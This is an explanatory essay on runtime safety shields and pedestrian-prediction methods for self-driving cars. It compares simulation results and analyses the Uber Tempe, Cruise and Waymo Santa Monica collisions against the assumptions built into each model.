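While driving, the car looks up Ψ in a table. If it is above the required level, 1 − ε, the normal controller stays in charge. Otherwise the system chooses the acceleration a closest to what the controller wanted that satisfies:

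(change in Ψ per m/s) × a + (change in Ψ per metre) × v ≥ −0.2 × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

The left side is how fast the safety probability changes over time. Suppose the required level is 90% and a car at 8 m/s has a safety probability of 85%. The right side is then 0.01, so the probability must rise by at least one percentage point per second. If each extra m/s of speed lowers the probability by 5 points and each metre driven towards the truck lowers it by 1 point, the car must brake at at least 1.8 m/s².

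A theorem guarantees that the safety probability stays above the required level if it starts there and the car satisfies the condition at every step. The published algorithm is slightly looser because it applies the condition only after the probability has fallen to the required level.

The test took place in CARLA, with a truck parked beside an intersection. Pedestrians came out from behind the truck at random times and crossed at a constant 1 m/s. The first pedestrian's arrival time was drawn from a distribution with a mean of about 1.5 seconds before truncation at zero, and the rest followed at intervals of about six seconds. The table averages the published results over five combinations of starting position and speed, with 50 trials each.

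| Method | Trials without a collision | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety probability rule | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Brake briefly whenever there is any risk | 99% | 37.7 s |
| Always stop at the intersection | 96% | 29.9 s |
| Phantom pedestrian | 89% | 33.6 s |
| TransFuser, a learned controller | 63% | 22.6 s |
| Track a set speed | 80% | 17.7 s |

The new rule and braking for any risk each had two collisions in 250 trials, but the new rule took 43% less time. In theory, the phantom-pedestrian method should have had no collisions, because it plans for the worst case and no pedestrian walked faster than it assumed. The paper attributes the method's 27 collisions to an inaccurate model of the car, which can cause collisions even when the assumptions about pedestrians are cautious.

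The comparison is limited because braking for any risk is a crude version of worst-case control, and a shield computed from a safety game might have been faster. With 50 trials, even a result of no collisions is compatible with a collision rate of up to 6%. The researchers also chose the pedestrians' arrival times and walking speed and used the same values to calculate the safety table, so a child running at 3 m/s would be outside the model. On a real street, engineers would have to estimate how often people step out from behind trucks, and the guarantee would be only as good as that estimate.

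The method also assumes that the car detects people as soon as they come into view, so it does not account for pedestrians the car misses or misreads.

### What Uber's test car assumed in Tempe

Real collisions can show which assumptions matter outside a simulator. The official accounts of the collisions below don't describe a formally synthesised shield, so they aren't evidence that shielding failed. There are also too few cases here to show how often such cars crash. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports an insurance-industry study in which Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers.

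On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. It was then roughly 100 m away and could have stopped in about 30 m.

Herzberg was visible to the car's sensors, and the software tracked her until the impact. But it classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a cyclist. It never predicted her path correctly and did not slow the car for her.

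Streetsblog SF (2019) quotes investigators as saying that the software could not predict the pedestrian's path because it kept reclassifying her. It also never recognised that she was trying to cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the same report: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

The car's model therefore didn't include pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It's less clear whether classifying her correctly and consistently would have saved her. If the software expected pedestrians to cross only at crosswalks, it might have labelled her correctly and still predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane.

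The crosswalk game contains a similar assumption. Its pedestrian can move in any direction, but the game covers only the last 100 m before a crosswalk. In Tempe, the next crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) beyond the crash site, so the table would not have included Herzberg's position.

If the software keeps changing how it classifies an object, a shield could treat the object's class as an unknown part of the state. For example, if the software has labelled an object a vehicle, a cyclist and an unknown object within a few seconds, the shield could allow only commands that would be safe whether the object is any of these or a pedestrian. The car would then sometimes brake for harmless objects. In the CARLA occlusion tests, TransFuser slowed down near trees and street lights, possibly because it took them for obstacles.

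Uber's car also lacked a useful fallback. The software determined 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent, but it was designed not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make the crash less severe. It relied on the human operator, who was looking down and had been streaming a television show on a phone. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system was off during testing. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (17.4 m/s). It was about 21 m from the point of impact when the software detected the danger. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would have slowed it to about 3 m/s by the point of impact, or to about 9 m/s if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to take effect.

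### What a shield does after an impact

In 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a now-defunct General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman 20 feet (6 m) after a human driver struck her. Streetsblog USA's account doesn't explain what Cruise's software inferred about the impact, so it doesn't show which variable or behaviour was missing from the car's model.

The collision does expose a gap in the shields described so far, whose calculations end at a collision. After a collision in the parking-lot model, every command has a zero chance of avoiding one, so every command passes the avoidance-ratio test and the shield doesn't favor staying still over driving off. The crosswalk game wouldn't keep the car stationary either, because it never treats speeds up to 2 m/s as unsafe.

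Protecting a person after an impact would require a variable in the model for whether someone might be touching the car or under it, and a separate rule in the specification that the car must not move while this is possible. Sensors may not cover the area under the car, so the shield would have to treat this as possible until evidence ruled it out.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The latest findings are in the NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV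 in front of it. She reported minor injuries.

The car hit her with the area around its front-right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost made it across.

In this case the girl was hidden, and the car apparently didn't fail to detect her once she was visible. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The company's own model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns reaction time. If the modelled driver also starts at 17 mph, the comparison doesn't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly outside a school.

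A slightly lower speed might have been enough. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever the initial speed. On Waymo's figures, the car could therefore have stopped within the distance it had if its initial speed had been no more than:

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped before reaching the girl, and she would have had slightly more time to get across. This estimate depends on Waymo's approximate speeds, and the NTSB has not published a braking analysis.

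The missing variable may have been how likely it was that a child was hidden at that place and time. Five days after the collision, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB says she ran out from a queue of cars at a stop sign. The difference could matter to a model that uses the surroundings to estimate risk, because children may be more likely to get out of double-parked cars than out of cars waiting in traffic.

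The public record doesn't show whether Waymo's software took the school into account. NHTSA asked the company how its cars identify school zones, children and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The car was driving 8 mph below the limit, which may have been because the software was allowing for hidden children or just because the car had just turned a corner.

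The NTSB had not determined a probable cause as of its March account. NHTSA announced a separate investigation on 9 November. A Reuters report on that investigation, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the Santa Monica case but gives no outcome.

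## Can the shield's model be updated while the car drives?

In Cano Córdoba's two case studies, the shield reads new positions and speeds at every step, but the model behind its lookup table never changes. The Waymo car in Santa Monica struck the girl at school drop-off time. For the same positions and speeds, a table computed months earlier would give the same answers at that hour as at midnight, unless the engineers had included time of day in the model.

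Other researchers update part of the model at runtime. How much this helps depends on how quickly the update takes effect, since a road may take an hour to ice over but a pedestrian can turn towards the car in less than a second.

### Re-estimating the probabilities

The traffic-light shields of Pranger and colleagues update their models from observations of the traffic they control. For each state and command, a program keeps a count for every possible outcome. All counts start at 1. After each observation, the program multiplies the counts by a discount factor λ, which is below 1, and adds 1 to the count for the outcome that occurred. An outcome's estimated probability is its count divided by the total. In one example with 162 possible outcomes and a λ of 0.9, the first observation raises the observed outcome's estimated probability from 0.6% to 1.3%.

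The discount gradually reduces the weight of old observations, so the model can follow changes in traffic. Every 500 seconds, the program builds a new MDP from its estimates and computes a new shield. In a simulation of part of Helsinki, the researchers blocked a highway, which sent cars through side streets. The shields at six junctions adapted and reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude.

Computing such a shield takes seconds, so updates could be more frequent. But an encounter with a pedestrian ends before the program can collect much data about that person. The method is better suited to slower changes, such as more people crossing on red after a concert. However much data the program collects, the model's variables also stay the same.

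A shield might also adapt to changes in how the car itself moves, such as on an icy road. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers changes in a machine's dynamics while the machine operates, and accounts for uncertainty in its predictions when it blocks actions. A similar shield for cars would need earlier data to learn from, and the researchers tested theirs only in simulation.

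A program can check whether the assumptions of a worst-case game still hold, although the game has no probabilities to re-estimate. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a checker monitors every step for events that the model rules out. If it finds one, the system weakens the broken assumption and computes a new shield. At the crosswalk, a person jogging at 3 m/s would trigger the checker. By then, the old guarantee may no longer hold, and the car needs a safe command while it waits for the new shield.

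### Combining shields as obstacles appear

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) keep their model of the robot fixed and change the list of places it must avoid. The simulated robot drives through unknown territory and detects obstacles only within a small square around it. On their coarsest grid, the square has 400 cells, each either blocked or free. Preparing a shield for every arrangement would mean computing 2^400 shields.

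The researchers instead prepare one shield per cell, as if that cell contained the only obstacle. While the robot drives, a program keeps only the commands that the shields for all the blocked cells allow. The parking-lot shield combines its tables for several pedestrians in the same way, which can leave the car with no permitted command. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by adding a step that works backwards from states with no permitted command and removes every command that could lead to one.

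This step would be harder to add in the parking lot. The robot's obstacles stand still, so the state contains only the robot's position and heading. With two walking pedestrians, the program would have to include both of their positions, which would require the large model that separate tables avoid.

The shield treats everything outside the square as an obstacle because it can't see there. The old shield stays in use until the new one has a safe command for the robot's current state. The robot never collided, though it sometimes got stuck. Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch.

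The robot chooses a command every 0.1 seconds, so it chooses ten commands during an update that takes one second. The old shield remains valid during the wait because the obstacles don't move, but it might not remain valid near a pedestrian, who may move.

### Every place a person could reach

A faster approach for people is to calculate where they could be over the next few seconds. A *reachable set* contains every position a person could occupy at a given time without exceeding certain limits on speed and acceleration. If the car's planned path avoids these positions at each moment, the plan is safe whatever the person does within those limits. Otherwise, the car has to brake or find another path.

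Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, assume a maximum speed of 2 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 0.6 m/s². If a person is at position p and moving with velocity v, then after t seconds:

distance from (p + v × t) ≤ ½ × 0.6 × t²

The program also removes positions that the person could reach only by exceeding the speed limit, and enlarges the set to allow for body size and measurement errors.

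Without those enlargements, the reachable set for a person walking at 1.4 m/s extends from 1.6 to 3.7 m ahead of the starting point after two seconds. The crosswalk game has the same speed limit but no velocity variable, so it allows any position from 4 m back to 4 m forward. The reachable set is smaller but still contains the steady walk of 2.8 m, to which the parking-lot model gives a probability of only 8%.

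Koschi and colleagues compared their predictions with recordings of 11 pedestrians made from a moving car and of 389 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. Every recorded position was inside the predicted set. This is good evidence that the predictions hold for ordinary walking, but the recordings from the car covered only people who walked, and the acceleration limit came from the same source as the Zurich recordings. The sets were also easier to stay inside because they included large allowances for measurement error, up to 0.96 m for position and 1.5 m/s for speed in the recordings from the car.

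Someone who suddenly starts running could leave the set. A child who accelerates from standing at the kerb at 2 m/s² covers 1 m in the first second, while the set extends only 0.3 m, not counting the allowances. The program raises its limits when it measures a higher speed or acceleration, but the child is already moving by then.

Reachable sets can also depend on changing conditions. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) presents a fast way to update them as the system or its surroundings change, but gives no formal guarantee that the updated sets are correct. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) proposes using such sets for robots near people.

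### Assuming that people follow the rules

Even a small reachable set often extends from the pavement into the road. A car that avoided all such sets would keep slowing down for people who did not intend to cross. Koschi and colleagues therefore start by assuming that pedestrians obey traffic rules, and drop each assumption when a person's movement contradicts it.

At first, the program predicts that a person will stay off the road except at crossings where they have priority. If the person is walking too fast to stop at the kerb, it predicts that they will step into the road and stop as soon as possible. If they keep going, it predicts that they will cross by the shortest route, within a corridor 2 m wide.

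In one recording, a pedestrian had just stepped into the road at 1.4 m/s, and the program still predicted that they would stop before reaching the other side. Half a second later, after the pedestrian had taken another step, it predicted a full crossing. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m in that half second.

In a simulated example, a car is travelling at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) when a pedestrian enters a crossing against a red light. Braking can no longer prevent a collision, so the car has to swerve into the next lane, which may be occupied. At 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), braking would have been enough. A model that never relied on pedestrians obeying the red light would have made the car slow down earlier, but it would also have made it slow down for everyone waiting at the kerb.

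Engineers can drop the assumptions in advance where they are doubtful. Koschi and colleagues suggest doing this for a child playing at the side of the road, and it might also make sense near a school. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a tool for this kind of prediction, drops assumptions separately for each road user, so one jaywalker doesn't change the predictions for everyone else. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the method to road users who may be hidden.

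Uber's software in Tempe did not account for jaywalkers. With these rules, it would have predicted that Herzberg would keep crossing once she was well into the road, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian.

### Predicting where someone is going

A car can also narrow its predictions by estimating a person's destination. Du, Huang and colleagues built such a system for small vehicles in pedestrian zones and tested it on an electric car in an indoor hall of about 280 m² (*Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, 2019).

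The system considers three goals for a person: crossing the car's path, or walking alongside it in either direction. It starts with 200 simulated pedestrians for each goal. As the real person moves, the system gives more weight to the simulated pedestrians whose positions match theirs. It then predicts a path to the goal with the most weight and widens that path by a fixed distance to allow for measurement error.

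The system calculates the car's reachable set from simulations that start at slightly different positions and speeds. If this set overlaps the person's widened path within the next three seconds, the car brakes. The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 1 m.

In the two real-vehicle situations that Du and colleagues show, the car correctly braked for a pedestrian predicted to cross and drove past one predicted to walk beside the lane. But the system checks only the pedestrian's most likely goal, so it ignores a 45% chance of crossing if another goal has a 55% chance. Du and colleagues tested only cases in which the predicted goal was correct, and they leave wrong predictions to future work.

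The reachable sets for the car weren't exact either, because they missed some possible movements. In replayed simulations, they contained the car's actual position 92% to 99% of the time, depending on how far ahead the system looked and how much initial uncertainty it allowed for.

The camera estimates a person's distance from their apparent width, using the further assumption that everyone is 0.47 m wide. A child two-thirds that width who is 10 m away would therefore seem to be 15 m away. Du and colleagues report errors of no more than 0.5 m in their hall, but do not say whether any of the pedestrians were children.

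### Noticing that the prediction is wrong

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, also predict movement towards a goal, but their system becomes less certain when a person stops walking as expected. The probability of each possible step depends on how well it fits the goal:

P(step) is proportional to e^(β × Q)

Q is higher for steps that lead more directly to the goal, and β measures confidence in the model. The system predicts that the person will walk almost straight to the goal when β is high, and that all steps are about equally likely when β is near zero. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after every observed movement.

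A simplified example with two possible values of β shows how fast this can work. Suppose a person is 5 m from their goal and can move 1 m forward, back, left or right. A step to the left has a probability of about 1 in 59,000 if β is 10, and about 25% if β is 0.05. If the system is 99% sure that β is 10 and the person steps left, its confidence in that value drops to 0.7%, and its next prediction is spread almost evenly across the four directions.

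The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations with a small drone. In one test, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's model didn't include. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than drones with a fixed high or low β. In another test, people walked to a destination missing from the model. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one arrived several seconds sooner.

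The drone's planner applied its 1% collision limit to the risk at the most dangerous moment, not to the total risk over the whole plan. If five moments each had a risk of 0.9%, the plan would pass, although the total could be as high as 4.5%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, but argue that the drone can change its plan as new observations arrive. Changing plans is easier for a drone flying at 0.25 m/s than for a car at 10 m/s, which needs 7 m to stop.

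### What the grid leaves behind

Reachable sets avoid the rounding errors of a 2 m grid because positions and speeds can take any value, but they still depend on simplified models. Koschi and colleagues represent a person as a disc with limits on speed and acceleration. Du and colleagues describe their car with five variables, none of which is road friction. All the methods below still rely on some fixed assumptions.

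| Method | What it observes | What it recalculates | Computing time | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking-lot shield | Positions, car's speed | Nothing | Table lookup | The whole model |
| Pranger and colleagues | Queues, traffic-light commands | Probabilities, cut-offs, shield | 0.06 to 15 s | Variables, possible outcomes |
| Corsi and colleagues | Nearby obstacles | Allowed commands | Fraction of a second to a few seconds | Obstacles don't move |
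| Koschi and colleagues | Person's position and velocity | Reachable positions, rules assumed | 5 to 66 ms | How limits and rules adapt |
| Du and colleagues | Person's position, car's state | Likely goal, car's reachable set | 0.1 to 0.16 s | Three possible goals |
| Fisac and colleagues | Person's movement | Confidence, predicted positions | Not reported | Person doesn't react to the drone |

Every method that predicts a person's movement also needs to detect the person first.

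### Learning from ordinary behaviour

Most pedestrians behave predictably, so a model that learns from them may become less cautious about the few who don't. Discounting old observations can make this worse. Suppose exactly every twentieth person at a junction steps out in front of the car, and the program uses the method of Pranger and colleagues with a λ of 0.9. Right after someone steps out, the estimated probability that the next person will do so is about 11%. The estimate then falls with each person who waits, and it reaches its lowest point, 1.5%, just before the next person steps out, although the true rate is 5%.

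The traffic-light experiments used a λ of 0.3, which would reduce the estimate to less than one in ten billion. Discounting old observations this quickly may be harmless for queues of cars, but not for rare movements by pedestrians. Without any discount, the estimate would approach 5%, but it would respond slowly to changes in people's behaviour.

The confidence-based method has a similar weakness. In the example with four directions, the system's confidence may reach 99% after a person has walked straight for a while. The estimated chance of a step to the left is then only about 0.25%, well below the drone's 1% limit. The prediction widens after the first unexpected step, which may be the step into the road. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the confidence drift back, between observations, towards an even spread.

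Dividing people into groups can also hide rare behaviour. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) calculates reachable sets from recordings of people who were behaving like the person ahead. These sets are smaller than those based on everyone. But if nobody recorded while waiting at the kerb ever ran into the road, the recordings contain no evidence that a waiting pedestrian might do so.

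Uncertainty intervals don't fully solve the problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests shields that learn these intervals during training. The intervals are narrower for situations the learner visits frequently, so those situations can look safer than rarely visited ones that are less dangerous. The shield may then keep the learner on a familiar but risky route.

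More frequent shield updates made the controller less safe in a test where an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random. The final controller had a 7.0% chance of an unsafe encounter when the program updated the shield every 2,000 training episodes, and a 12.9% chance when it updated the shield every 250. In another test, more frequent updates made the controller safer, so updating more often does not always help or always harm.

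The learner also ignored the shield and acted at random in 5% of steps, to collect data on actions the shield would block. A car can't do that near people, so the data would have to come from a simulator, which again depends on assumptions about how pedestrians behave.

Koschi and colleagues avoid some of these problems because ordinary behaviour never lowers their limits on speed and acceleration. If a person jogs at 3 m/s, the program raises that person's speed limit to at least 3.1 m/s, but a hundred people strolling at 1 m/s don't bring the limit below 2 m/s. A learning shield could likewise use new observations to add possible movements but never to remove them. The car would then adapt to joggers but stay just as cautious near people who have always waited at the kerb.
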